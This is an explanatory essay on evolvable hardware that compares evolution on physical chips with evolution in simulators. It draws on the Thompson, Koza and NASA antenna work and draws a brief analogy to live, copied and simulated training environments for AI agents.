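# Intrinsic and extrinsic evolution of hardware, and what they teach about training environments for AI agents

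## Evolving circuits on chips and in simulators

Evolvable hardware is a field of engineering in which a computer program designs electronic circuits by imitating natural selection. The program produces many candidate circuits, tests each one, and makes new candidates by mixing and altering those that did best. Since researchers took up the idea in the early 1990s, they have had to choose where to test the candidates. They can load each one onto a real chip and measure its behaviour (intrinsic evolution), or simulate it in software (extrinsic evolution). The two methods tend to produce different circuits. They also differ in how well the results carry over to other chips and in which unintended ways of scoring well the search finds. People who train robots and AI agents face a similar choice, since an agent can practise on the system it will eventually work in, on a copy of that system, or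 in a simulation.

### The genetic algorithm

The usual search procedure is the genetic algorithm. Sipper, Sanchez and colleagues (1997) define it in *A Phylogenetic, Ontogenetic, and Epigenetic View of Bio-Inspired Hardware Systems* as an iterative procedure on a population of constant size, in which each individual is a finite string of symbols that encodes a possible solution. For circuits, the string is usually a row of bits. The string is called the genotype, to distinguish it from the circuit it describes.

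In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) set out to evolve a circuit that distinguishes a low tone from a high one. His program began with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits each. For each string in turn, it set up the corresponding circuit on a chip and ran a five-second test that produced a single score. The formula for this score is the fitness function. Nearly all random circuits are useless, and the best of the first fifty scored above zero only because of noise in the measurement.

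The program then copied the fittest string unchanged into the new generation and filled the other 49 places with offspring. It chose parents by fitness rank, so that the top string had on average twice as many offspring as the one in the middle. With a probability of 0.7, an offspring came from two parents by crossover, which means cutting both strings at the same random point and joining the front of one to the back of the other. If the parents are 11010010 and 00111001 and the cut falls after the third bit, one child is 11011001. Mutation then flipped an average of 2.7 of each offspring's 1,800 bits at random. The program tested the fifty new strings and repeated the cycle. Thompson let it run for 5,000 generations, or roughly 250,000 tests.

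Everything in this procedure hangs on the fitness function, because selection has no other information about what the designer wants. For small logic circuits Sekanina, in *Evolutionary hardware design*, gives a standard one. Take a circuit with n inputs and m outputs, try all 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, and let b be the number of output bits that come out right. Then

fitness = b, as long as b < m × 2ⁿ;
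fitness = b + (gates available − gates used), once every bit is right.

A circuit that adds two two-bit numbers has four inputs and three outputs, so it must get 3 × 16 = 48 bits right before the search starts to reduce the number of gates. Each extra input doubles the number of input combinations. Gordon and Bentley point out in *On Evolvable Hardware* that one complete test of a circuit with eighty inputs, at a million combinations a second, would take longer than the age of the universe. The score for a large circuit therefore reflects only a sample of its behaviour.

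### Configurable chips and the digital abstraction

Testing hundreds of thousands of circuits on real hardware requires a chip that a computer can rewire in moments, such as a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). Thompson's earlier paper, *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, describes an FPGA as an array of hundreds of logic blocks, a set of wires between them, and electronic switches that determine what each block does and what it connects to. Memory cells on the chip hold the switch settings. For example, a block with two inputs has four possible input combinations, so four bits, one for the output of each combination, can specify any of the sixteen possible logic functions. Other bits set the wiring and the connections to the chip's pins. Engineers call the whole file of configuration bits the bitstream, and it can serve directly as the genotype for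 evolution.

Not every FPGA suited the purpose. Sipper and colleagues list two obstacles in the early models: bitstreams ran to tens of thousands of bits, too long to search, and many random ones described invalid circuits, some with short circuits in them. Thompson used a new chip, the Xilinx XC6216, on which all internal connections run in one direction, so that no bitstream can damage it. He also restricted evolution to a corner of 10 × 10 cells out of 64 × 64, at 18 bits a cell. Xilinx published the meaning of every bit. It later discontinued the series, and manufacturers went over to encrypted formats. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame this for the halt in work of Thompson's kind, where other reviewers had pointed to slow tests and the difficulty of scaling up. They resumed it on a Lattice chip whose format outsiders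 had reverse-engineered. (A few laboratories have used a finer-grained device, the field-programmable transistor array or FPTA, which a program can reconfigure transistor by transistor.)

The voltages inside an FPGA vary continuously, but designers treat those near the supply voltage as 1 and those near zero as 0. A logic gate is a small group of transistors with high gain, meaning that a slight change at the input swings the output almost to the supply voltage or to zero, where it stays. When it switches, the output passes through every voltage in between, which takes up to about five nanoseconds per cell on Thompson's chip. Most digital circuits therefore have a clock, a regular pulse that holds back each step until the gates have settled.

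This way of treating the hardware is called the digital abstraction. As Gordon and Bentley explain, the manufacturer guarantees that the gates will behave like ideal ones within a stated range of operating conditions, provided the designer respects the timing rules, so a design that works on one chip of the type should work on all of them. In exchange, the designer cannot use anything the transistors do between the voltage levels for 0 and 1. A genetic algorithm that writes configuration bits does not have to follow these rules. It can connect gates in loops with no clock, and the gates may then oscillate or hover at voltages that represent neither 0 nor 1.

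### What a simulator computes

SPICE, the best-known simulator for analogue circuits, starts from a list of components and the points (nodes) where their terminals meet. For each kind of component, it has an equation that relates current to voltage. The current through a resistor is V/R, the current into a capacitor is C × dV/dt, and a transistor has a longer, nonlinear formula with many parameters. The currents flowing into any node must add up to zero. SPICE solves these equations together for the node voltages, advances time by a small step, and solves them again.

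Nothing missing from the list can affect the answer. On a real chip, neighbouring wires influence each other slightly, all the gates disturb the power supply they share, and no two chips are exactly alike. A simulation includes these effects only if somebody has added them. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, also notes that the component formulas work best for transistors in conventional arrangements. Evolved circuits often contain unconventional ones, where real devices depart considerably from the formulas, and Layzell thought such circuits unlikely to work once built.

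Other simulators are much coarser than SPICE. In a study of slow oscillators, Thompson simulated a hundred logic gates, gave each a random delay of between one and five nanoseconds, and tracked when each one switched between 0 and 1. The simulation modelled timing in detail but left out intermediate voltages, so no circuit could evolve to use them.

### Where the terms come from

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto. Thompson credits him with both in a footnote, and Thompson's 1996 paper traces "intrinsic" to a 1993 conference paper in which de Garis proposed to grow an artificial brain. Layzell also gives 1993, while Gordon and Bentley cite a 1994 journal article on the same project. De Garis turned to hardware for speed. He had been evolving neural networks to steer a simulated four-legged animal, and each network he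 added slowed the simulation on his computer. His later report, *CAM-BRAIN*, describes treating the instructions that configure a programmable chip as the chromosomes of a genetic algorithm and rewriting the circuit for each chromosome.

Whitley and colleagues date the start of the field to another 1993 paper, "Evolving Hardware with Genetic Learning", by Tetsuya Higuchi, de Garis and others. Sipper and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Wirt Atmar to use a chip's configuration bits as the genome, and John Koza had already evolved small logic circuits, though mainly to show what his method of evolving computer programs could do.

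Much of the field's first work took place in software. According to Gordon and Bentley, the early experiments at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba scored circuits in a logic simulator because the target chip would fail after about 10,000 rewrites. A population the size of Thompson's would reach that limit in 200 generations. The Tsukuba researchers also banned feedback loops, so that no circuit could depend on the exact timing of its gates and the chip would produce the same outputs as the simulator.

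Sekanina uses the now-standard distinction, in which evolution is intrinsic if every candidate circuit runs on a physical device, and extrinsic if a simulator evaluates the candidates and only the final circuit goes onto a chip. Sipper and colleagues call these on-line and off-line evolution. A scheme that uses both kinds of test is mixtrinsic. Sekanina adds that the result of extrinsic evolution can always be reproduced in the simulator it came from, but a circuit evolved on a real chip may depend on something no simulator includes.

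Gordon and Bentley caution that whether circuits are tested on a chip or in a simulator rarely determines by itself what kind of circuit can evolve. A real chip will yield ordinary digital designs if the experimenter permits only clocked logic, and a simulator could in principle represent any circuit, given enough time and care. In practice, experimenters tend to relax the design rules when they use real chips and keep them when they use simulators. A fair number of comparisons between the methods therefore change both things at once and cannot show which one made the difference.

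### Words for what goes wrong

A solution is portable if it still works on another chip, or after a move between hardware and simulator. To measure how much nominally identical chips differ, Whitley and colleagues loaded one oscillator onto four FPGAs of the same model in the same room. It ran at 9.365 MHz on the slowest and 9.912 MHz on the fastest, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. They had designed the oscillator by hand, so the differences came from the chips rather than from evolution. A clocked design would still work despite a spread of that size, but a circuit that depends on exact delays might not.

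A robust circuit keeps working when conditions change on the same chip, such as when the room gets warmer or the supply voltage drops. A circuit can have one property without the other. The reality gap, which is the difference between how a solution behaves in simulation and in the real world, is the long-standing concern about extrinsic evolution.

While preparing his tone experiment, Thompson ran into a small exploit, a way of scoring well that the designer did not intend. His fitness function rewarded any difference between the circuit's average output during one tone and its average output during the other. A circuit that only connected its input to its output should have scored zero. But the electronics that did the averaging responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so these useless circuits earned a little fitness, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson fixed the fault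 by weighting the two readings with constants that differ by about 0.7 per cent, after which a plain connection scored zero. The fault was in the measuring apparatus, which every test on real hardware has, and not in a simulator.

### From circuits to agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action using its policy, a rule that is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. The training environment returns a new observation and, at some steps, a numerical reward. Over an attempt of T steps the agent collects r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of this sum. Most such algorithms use the rewards to estimate whether to raise or lower each number in the policy, whereas a genetic algorithm changes bits at random and keeps the variants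 that score well. The training environment consists of everything the agent acts on and the code that computes the reward. For an agent that will handle refunds in a shop's software, a live environment is the shop's actual system, a copied one is a working duplicate cut off from it, and a simulated one is a program or another model that imitates its responses.

In the analogy with evolvable hardware, the policy corresponds to the circuit, the reward to the fitness score, the live environment to the chip, and the simulated environment to the circuit simulator. The closest match for the copied environment is perhaps a second chip of the same model, which is nominally identical but slightly different. The analogy is imperfect because in intrinsic evolution the circuit is made from the chip it is tested on, whereas a policy runs on its own computers and acts on the live environment from outside.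 A circuit can therefore come to depend on the physics of one particular chip. Only experiments with agents can settle whether a policy comes to depend in a comparable way on the peculiarities of one live system.

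## The case for testing circuits on the real chip

Thompson, who worked at the University of Sussex, tested every candidate circuit on real hardware mainly because he wanted his evolved circuits to use the physics of the chip. Engineers take care to keep that physics from affecting the result. He thought they had to, because otherwise nobody could design anything, but that a genetic algorithm did not. Other researchers have put more weight on speed, because a chip can often respond to a test long before a simulator could compute the response.

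### What design rules are for

An engineer who wanted to use all the physical behavior of a chip would need coupled differential equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it. As Thompson points out, the engineer would also have to consider all the equations at every stage of the design. Since that is hopeless, designers divide the system into parts they can understand one at a time and restrict how the parts may influence each other. They then treat each part as a unit and repeat the procedure one level up. This procedure produced the digital abstraction, including the clock.

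Designers follow these rules so that a simplified model of the chip stays accurate. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) argue that evolution on a real chip doesn't rely on such a model. The algorithm changes a few bits and judges the result only by the score of the chip's behaviour, so the circuit needs no clock and no division into modules. Without them it is a continuous-time system, and digital circuits are a small subset of such systems. Some circuits outside that subset might do a given job with fewer parts, because delays and stray capacitances that a designer would suppress can contribute to the behaviour. Evolution might also use properties that no designer could know about. Thompson gives the example of a delay inside the chip that nobody can observe from outside, and suggests that a defective cell could be useful for whatever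 function it happened to perform.

A simulator is also a model, so the argument counts against extrinsic evolution too. A program that included every physical effect would be far too slow to run hundreds of thousands of tests.

Dropping the rules does make the search much larger. A string of 1,800 bits has about 10⁵⁴² possible values, nearly all of them useless, and one might expect a genetic algorithm to do better in a smaller space of sensible designs. The Sussex group's reply drew on a theory of Inman Harvey's about populations whose members are almost identical. Many mutations make no difference to the score. A population can therefore drift a long way through the space of possible strings without losing what it has gained, until some further mutation turns out to help. The mutation rate has to be high enough for this drift, but above a critical rate the population falls apart. Thompson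 and colleagues take the critical rate per bit from work on molecular evolution:

m = ln(σ) / l

Here l is the length of the string, and σ is the factor by which the best string out-reproduces the average of the others. For values of σ between 2 and 20, m × l is between about 0.7 and 3 mutations per string. Bits that have no effect do not count towards l, and crossover helps to weed out bad mutations, so the group recommended between one and five mutations per string. The rate of 2.7 in the tone experiment came from this theory and a little trial and error.

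They also concede that evolution may benefit from some kind of modularity, though not necessarily the kind an engineer would design. The biologist Günter Wagner had argued that separate functions should depend on separate genes, because otherwise a mutation that improves one function will tend to damage the others.

### A robot controller with 32 bits of memory

The group's first test on real hardware was a controller for Mr Chips, a two-wheeled robot 46 centimetres across. Thompson wanted the robot to keep away from the walls of an empty 2.9 by 4.2 metre arena. The robot had two fixed sonars, one pointing left and one right, which fired five times a second. Each put out a pulse that lasted until the first echo came back.

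A conventional controller would have timers to turn the pulse lengths into numbers, a clocked logic circuit to compute a speed for each wheel, and two more circuits to turn the speeds into pulses for the motors. Thompson kept only the logic circuit, which was a memory chip used as a look-up table. Each address in the table had four bits, two from the sonars and two from the circuit's current state. The two bits stored at that address gave the next state and also drove the motors. With sixteen possible addresses, the table needed 32 bits of memory.

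The genotype contained these 32 bits and a further 16 for the period of the clock, which could run at anything from about 2 Hz to several kilohertz. It also determined, for each signal, whether that signal waited for the clock or passed straight through. The score for a trial was the average over time of

e^(−kₓx²) + e^(−k_y y²) − s

where x and y are the robot's distances from the centre of the room in the two directions, and s is 1 when the robot stands still and 0 otherwise. Each exponential term falls from 1 at the centre to 0.1 at the wall. Every controller had four trials of 30 seconds from different starting positions, and only the worst of the four counted.

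During evolution, Thompson ran the circuits on real hardware but simulated the room. The robot's wheels spun in the air while a computer measured their speed, calculated where the robot would have gone, and fed the circuit artificial sonar echoes with realistic noise. After 35 generations, the best controllers avoided the walls well, and they still did when Thompson put the robot on the floor of the actual arena.

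Thompson and colleagues report control runs that are directly relevant to the theory. When every signal had to wait for the clock, as in a conventional design, all three runs failed. When no signal was clocked, each of three runs produced a controller that recognisably avoided walls but was much worse than those from runs in which evolution could choose which signals to clock. Three runs per condition is a small sample, but the comparison changed only the design rules, not the hardware, so it is better evidence about the rules than most experiments in the field offer.

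It is weaker evidence for the need to test on a chip. Thompson argued that nobody could simulate this machine, because its behaviour would depend on glitches and on gates caught between 0 and 1, but he did not measure whether it did. One of the successful controllers ran on a 9 Hz clock, about twice the rate of the sonars, so at least part of its behaviour took place over tenths of a second, and such effects may not have mattered much at that timescale.

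The group also tested the controller's tolerance to faults by flipping each of its 32 memory bits in turn and running the robot sixteen times with each fault. The controller was fairly tolerant, though they could not tell how much of this came from evolution and how much from the circuit's design. When they made one harmful fault permanent and let the population keep evolving, it regained its earlier scores within ten generations.

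### The tone discriminator

The robot controller still had a clock, although evolution set its speed. Logic gates switch in nanoseconds, and it was unclear whether gates alone could produce behaviour a million times slower. The simulation of a hundred gates mentioned earlier was a first attempt to find out. Thompson and colleagues rewarded networks for oscillating at close to 1 kHz. The best network in the first generation oscillated at about 18 MHz, and the best after 40 generations at about 4 kHz. The later network worked by beating, in which several trains of spikes at slightly different frequencies combine into a much slower rhythm, as two musical notes of nearly the same pitch do.

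Thompson then set a comparable problem on a real chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting ticks between one rise of the input and the next. An external resistor and capacitor would also work. Thompson supplied neither, so the only time reference was the behaviour of the circuit's cells. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, some five orders of magnitude longer. Thompson reports that many people thought it could not work.

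The circuits evolved in a 10 × 10 corner of cells on the Xilinx XC6216, with one input and one output in fixed positions. Each cell connects only to its four neighbours. It can compute any logic function of two inputs and a few functions of three, and on each side it can output either its own result or a signal arriving from another side. The genetic algorithm used the settings described earlier.

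Each test started with a reset of the chip, to clear away anything left over from the previous circuit. After loading the new one, the apparatus played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in an order that changed at random from test to test. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If iₜ is the reading for burst t, the score as Thompson defines it is

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the five 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the five 10 kHz bursts) |

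with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so the output may go high for either tone.

The odd-looking constants prevent the exploit described earlier. With k₁ = k₂, a plain wire from input to output got a small positive score, and any small change to it lowered the score.

An earlier version of the score had failed for a different reason. It registered only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1. No circuit in a random population can do any part of the task, and the first useful mutation may shift the average output by only a fraction of a volt for one of the tones. The earlier version scored such a circuit the same as a useless one, so selection could not favor it. With the integrator, even a slight difference affected the score.

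An oscilloscope on the output pin showed how the best circuit of the day behaved.

| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high part | The same |
| 650 | Mostly high, with occasional pulses to a low voltage | Still roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 V | Still not steady |
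| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | Steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes |

The fitness formula probably explains why a neat half-solution at generation 1,100 gave way to a messy output by generation 1,400. A circuit that holds 5 volts for one tone and copies the other, averaging 2.5 volts, gets only half of the maximum difference between the two averages. A circuit whose output is mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other can score higher, even if the waveform is ragged. By generation 2,550, Thompson writes, the waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The gates were no longer doing logic, and evolution was using whatever their transistors do when connected in arbitrary loops. Some time before generation 2,800, the output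 also switched which tone it was high for, which didn't affect the score because the formula uses the absolute difference.

The last spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and another thousand generations brought no visible change. The whole run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests, while Thompson worked on another project. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no delay that he could see. It also coped with frequencies that had played no part in the evolution: the output stayed high for everything above 4.5 kHz and low for everything below 1.6 kHz, and flickered in between. (Heating the chip shifted these limits, and moving the circuit elsewhere on the chip lowered its score.)

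### How the circuit worked

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first discarded the cells and wires with no possible path to the output, about half of the total. Then a program picked cells at random, one at a time, clamped each one's output at 0 or 1, and repeated the test. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place. This went wrong in the top-left corner, where each clamp did too little harm to register but together they did a good deal. For those cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

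Of the thirty-two cells that remained, some had no connected path to the output, but Thompson could not clamp them without making the circuit worse. Clamping most of these cells had a small effect, such as an unwanted pulse or a slight delay when the tone changed. One cell, in the bottom-right part of the circuit, was essential even though nothing used the result it computed. Two working connections did pass through it. Thompson supposed that these cells influenced their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

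Popular retellings have exaggerated this part. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* reports that the chip used 37 of its 100 logic gates. The passage continues, as reposted by sowbug (2012) in *On the Origin of Circuits*, with the claim that five cells are cut off from the rest and that disabling any one of them destroys the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. The correct number is 32, and only one of the unconnected cells, in the bottom right, had a severe effect when disabled. The 37 may come from adding the five unconnected cells to a total that already included them.

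The same article remarks that nobody had any idea how the circuit worked. That was a fair statement in 1996. An FPGA is hard to study from the inside because test equipment can reach only a small region of the chip, as Paul Layzell, Thompson's colleague at Sussex, complained. But in 1999 Thompson and Layzell published an analysis that explained most of how the circuit worked.

They began by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate and drawing the circuit diagram. The circuit has several feedback loops, which can oscillate while the input is low. When the input goes high, it overrides the other signals at certain gates and breaks every loop except one at the output, which holds its value. The gates come to rest within about 20 nanoseconds and stay at rest until the input falls. The output changes only after that, within 200 nanoseconds, and the circuit needs only a single pulse to respond.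 The input stays high for 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz, so the circuit responds to the length of the pulse even though its gates are at rest for nearly all of it.

The two researchers found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals one at a time to an outside pin and saw no change. They also built a small detector on the chip to catch pulses too short to show up at a pin, and it detected none. A simulation in a version of SPICE never reproduced the behaviour, whatever delays and stray capacitances they tried. A copy of the circuit built from separate chips didn't reproduce it either.

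The best clue came from the circuit's ancestry. The first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its parent always oscillated at the lower rate. Yet the two had the same logic diagram and differed only in such things as where a cell took an input it did not use. So the timing had to come from some physical property of the chip that the diagram leaves out. Something changes slowly during the pulse and slightly alters the state from which the loops start oscillating when the pulse ends. The difference shows in the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation, and the rest of the circuit turns it into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell could simulate that last stage. They ruled out self-heating and several other possible causes of the slow change, but could only guess that a stray capacitance charged or discharged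 during the pulse.

The position of the unconnected cells helps explain why they matter. All of them lie on or beside the paths that carry signals from the oscillating loops to the rest of the circuit. The delays on those paths are critical, and altering those delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells. The analysis also showed that the circuit is unlikely to work for months and then suddenly fail through slow internal drift, because every high half-cycle resets the whole circuit.

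This strongly supports Thompson's theory. Evolution built a timer from an effect that two specialists could not identify afterwards and that their simulator did not contain, so extrinsic evolution with that simulator would not have found this circuit. It is less certain that the effect was worth having. It mattered so much here because Thompson had forbidden a clock. He thought it reasonable to say that the circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need for the same problem, but admitted that "genius designers" might prove him wrong. The experiment included no rival design for comparison, and no run under digital rules like the control runs with the robot.

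### Speed

The other argument for testing on the chip is speed. Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues, in *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture*, estimate that it is several orders of magnitude faster than simulation. Their example is a circuit that converts an analogue signal to digital form 100,000 times a second. The chip produces a result in 10 microseconds, whereas the simulator SPICE, running on a fast computer, would need a second even on an over-optimistic estimate. That makes the chip 100,000 times faster. The gap widens as circuits grow or models become more accurate, because the simulator then has more to compute.

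The group, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compared the two methods on one task. They had built a chip with eight transistors and 24 programmable switches, and wanted a circuit whose output current followed a bell-shaped curve as the input voltage rose. In simulation, an evolutionary run took about 20 minutes on a supercomputer, usually with 64 processors, or two days on a workstation. The group estimated that a run on the chip could take about five seconds, but the runs they had achieved so far were slower. Four chips in parallel tested 1,000 circuits in 8.25 seconds, and a solution took 20 to 30 generations of 1,000 circuits, or about three to four minutes. That was about five to seven times faster than the supercomputer and several hundred times faster than the workstation, though these ratios are rough because the populations differed in size. The data-acquisition equipment limited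 the chips' speed, and the group expected another tenfold gain once they had fixed this.

A chip can't run a test faster than the circuit responds, so Stoica and colleagues exclude circuits that take seconds to react. The output of their bell-curve circuit began to weaken when they swept the input more than a thousand times a second, so they could reliably test at most a thousand circuits a second on one chip. Testing a circuit at a speed other than the one it is meant for can also give a false score.

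Thompson's own experiments were slow because audio tones need long tests. Testing 250,000 circuits for five seconds each takes about two weeks. But a slow test on hardware may still be faster than a detailed simulation of the same circuit. In the simulated oscillator experiment, each trial covered at most 10 milliseconds of circuit time, so all 40 generations of 30 networks covered no more than 12 seconds. Thompson and colleagues stopped there, with the scores still rising, because even this coarse simulator was taking too long.

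Testing takes longer when the circuit controls a robot. One generation of 30 controllers, each given four half-minute trials, took an hour, and a faster chip would not have shortened it because the wheels and sonar echoes set the pace. De Garis had proposed putting a high-speed simulation of the robot's surroundings on the same chip as the controller. Thompson objected that the finished controller would then have to be slowed down by the same factor to work in the real world. This is easy for a clocked circuit, whose clock can be turned down, but impractical for one that relies on the natural delays of its transistors. Speeding up the world this way therefore means giving up much of the physics that was Thompson's reason for using a real chip.

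## The case for testing circuits in simulation

Thompson's tone discriminator relied on a physical effect in one corner of one chip that he and Layzell never identified. That was no drawback in an experiment, but a company that wants to sell a circuit needs a design that its engineers can check and its factory can make thousands of times. A simulator is better suited to producing such a design.

Extrinsic evolution produces a description of a circuit that lists its components, their values and their connections. Anyone with the same simulator can reproduce the circuit's behaviour, and a manufacturer can build from the description without owning any particular chip. The circuit is also easier to analyse, because a simulator gives the voltage at every node at every moment, whereas Thompson and Layzell had to bring signals on a physical chip out to a pin one at a time.

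Simulated tests can run in parallel on as many processors as the experimenter can afford, and a circuit gets the same score on each. Physical chips are less interchangeable. Whitley and colleagues found that one oscillator ran at a different speed on each of their four FPGAs, and that they could not spread an experiment over several chips. The problem isn't universal, since the group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory did test on four chips at once.

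Testing circuits in simulation also avoids damaging hardware. In *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues (2004) mention that their earlier populations included circuits that drew enormous currents, and that they made no attempt to weed these out. On a real board, such circuits could have destroyed components.

### Koza's analogue circuits

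John Koza's method is genetic programming, in which each individual is a small computer program rather than a row of bits. For circuit design, the program is a set of instructions for building a circuit. *Automated design of both the topology and sizing of analog electrical circuits* describes the process, which starts every circuit from the same simple "embryonic" one and lets the instructions alter part of it. One instruction turns a wire into a resistor, another inserts a transistor, and others split a component in two or connect distant points. Software converts the finished circuit into a component list, simulates it with a modified version of SPICE and computes a score from the result. Crossover swaps branches between two parents' programs. Evolution therefore determines the parts and the connections as well as the component values.

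The populations were far larger than those in hardware experiments, with up to 640,000 circuits on a machine with 64 processors. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load one circuit onto their FPGA. At that rate, just loading one generation of 640,000 circuits would take 26 days.

Koza's results improved as his computers did. Between 1987 and 2002, the processor cycles available to his group each day rose 13,900-fold, by the group's own count. The first machine solved only toy problems. A 64-processor machine, used from 1995 to 2000, produced circuits that matched inventions patented in the twentieth century. A cluster of 1,000 Pentium computers then duplicated the function of six inventions patented after 2000, and every run on those six problems succeeded. A patent is a useful benchmark because an examiner with no stake in genetic programming has already judged the invention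 to be new and not obvious.

Koza and colleagues acknowledge that matching the function of a patented circuit in SPICE is still some way from having a product. Their fitness measures had rarely combined more than four requirements. They had ignored the physical layout of the parts and the stray electrical effects that come with it. They had also ignored what engineers call corners, the extremes of temperature, supply voltage, manufacturing variation, load and input at which a circuit must still work. If each of N conditions can be high or low, there are 2ᴺ combinations to simulate, so these five would require 32 simulations for every candidate.

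A SPICE run at one temperature, with one supply voltage and one set of transistor parameters, tests a circuit on a single simulated device. The circuit can come to depend on the exact values in that model, much as Thompson's came to depend on a particular chip. This weakens the claim that simulated circuits aren't tied to one device. The experimenter can vary the model, though that takes more computing, and a group at NASA did so with an antenna.

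### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission was to study the Earth's magnetic field with three satellites, each about half a metre across. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) gives the requirements for the antenna. Between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, in every direction around it, the signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions (a gain of 0 dBic). The antenna also had to reflect little power back down its feed line, as measured by the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which is the highest voltage along the line divided by the lowest. The ratio is 1 when nothing is reflected, and the limits were 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency.

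The group ran two genetic algorithms. One evolved the coordinates of the bends in a wire. The other evolved programs made of commands such as "go forward 1 cm" and "turn 30 degrees", which could also branch. In both, the genotype described a single arm, and the software added three rotated copies. The populations were only 50 and 200, and an electromagnetic simulator called NEC4 evaluated every candidate. For the branching antennas the score to be minimised was

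F = v × g × o

where v grows with the VSWR at the two frequencies, g with the total shortfall in gain over sample directions five degrees apart, and o with the number of directions in which the gain falls below about zero.

Lohn and colleagues allowed for errors in the simulation by setting the target gain at 0.5 dBic instead of the required 0. They also simulated each branching antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and counted only the worst score. This was meant to allow for imprecise manufacture, and the antennas also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies. Simulating the whole satellite would have taken too long, so during evolution they modeled the antenna on an infinite metal plane. They then re-simulated the best designs on a plate with the size and shape of the satellite's top.

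The researchers built the best antenna from each algorithm. They write that the antenna from the branching algorithm met all the requirements and that tests in an echo-free chamber confirmed this. But its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted acceptable values once this was corrected. The explanation is plausible, but their claim that the antenna met the VSWR requirement rested on a prediction.

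This antenna never flew, because NASA changed the orbit while the antenna was going through qualification tests. The new orbit required some gain directly above the antenna, where a design with four identical arms has none. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the group switched to a single arm, ruled out branches because they had proved hard to make precisely, and changed the fitness function. The group evolved a new design in less than a month, and its prototype passed the chamber tests. The satellites carried the new antenna into space on 22 March 2006. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) describe it in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

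A contractor had meanwhile designed an antenna by conventional methods. The satellite carries one antenna on top and one underneath, and on a mock-up, two of the contractor's antennas reached 38 per cent efficiency, while two evolved ones reached 93 per cent. The evolved antenna also took about three person-months of work, while the contractor's took five. The two designs are not quite comparable, because the contractor had aimed for a different pattern, with the strongest signal near the horizon.

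The antenna that flew met its requirements in chamber tests, which is coarser evidence of the simulator's accuracy than a match between predicted and measured curves. For another antenna, evolved for a NASA communications satellite, Linden and colleagues say that laboratory results "correspond well with simulation". An antenna is a favourable case for simulation because it is a piece of bent wire with no transistors, and its shape largely determines its behaviour. The group recommends the method only where a sufficiently fast and accurate simulator exists. Some circuits evolved in simulation have failed on real hardware.

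### Complete checks for digital circuits

Digital circuits suit simulation better still, because the digital abstraction means the simulator doesn't have to predict the physics. If a circuit has no feedback loops, its settled output depends only on its inputs. A program can then check the circuit against its truth table, which lists the correct outputs for every combination of inputs. If every row matches, the circuit is correct on every chip of that type, throughout the manufacturer's guaranteed range of temperature and voltage. The same test on hardware would show only that one chip gave the right answers on one occasion. A simple logic simulation doesn't model how long the outputs take to settle, so the designer has to check that separately.

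Checking only some of the rows may not be enough. Gordon and Bentley describe an attempt by Miller and Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, which has only 64 input combinations. When the fitness function used a fixed subset of these, evolution never found a circuit that worked for all 64. Drawing a new random subset in each generation didn't help either.

For circuits with many inputs, a complete truth-table check takes too long. Sekanina describes a method he and Vasicek developed to avoid this check when reducing the number of gates in a working circuit. After a mutation slightly changes the circuit, the program connects the old and new versions to the same inputs and adds gates that output 1 whenever the two disagree. It translates the combined circuit into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula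 true. If the solver proves that there are none, the two circuits are equivalent, and the fitness is the new circuit's gate count.

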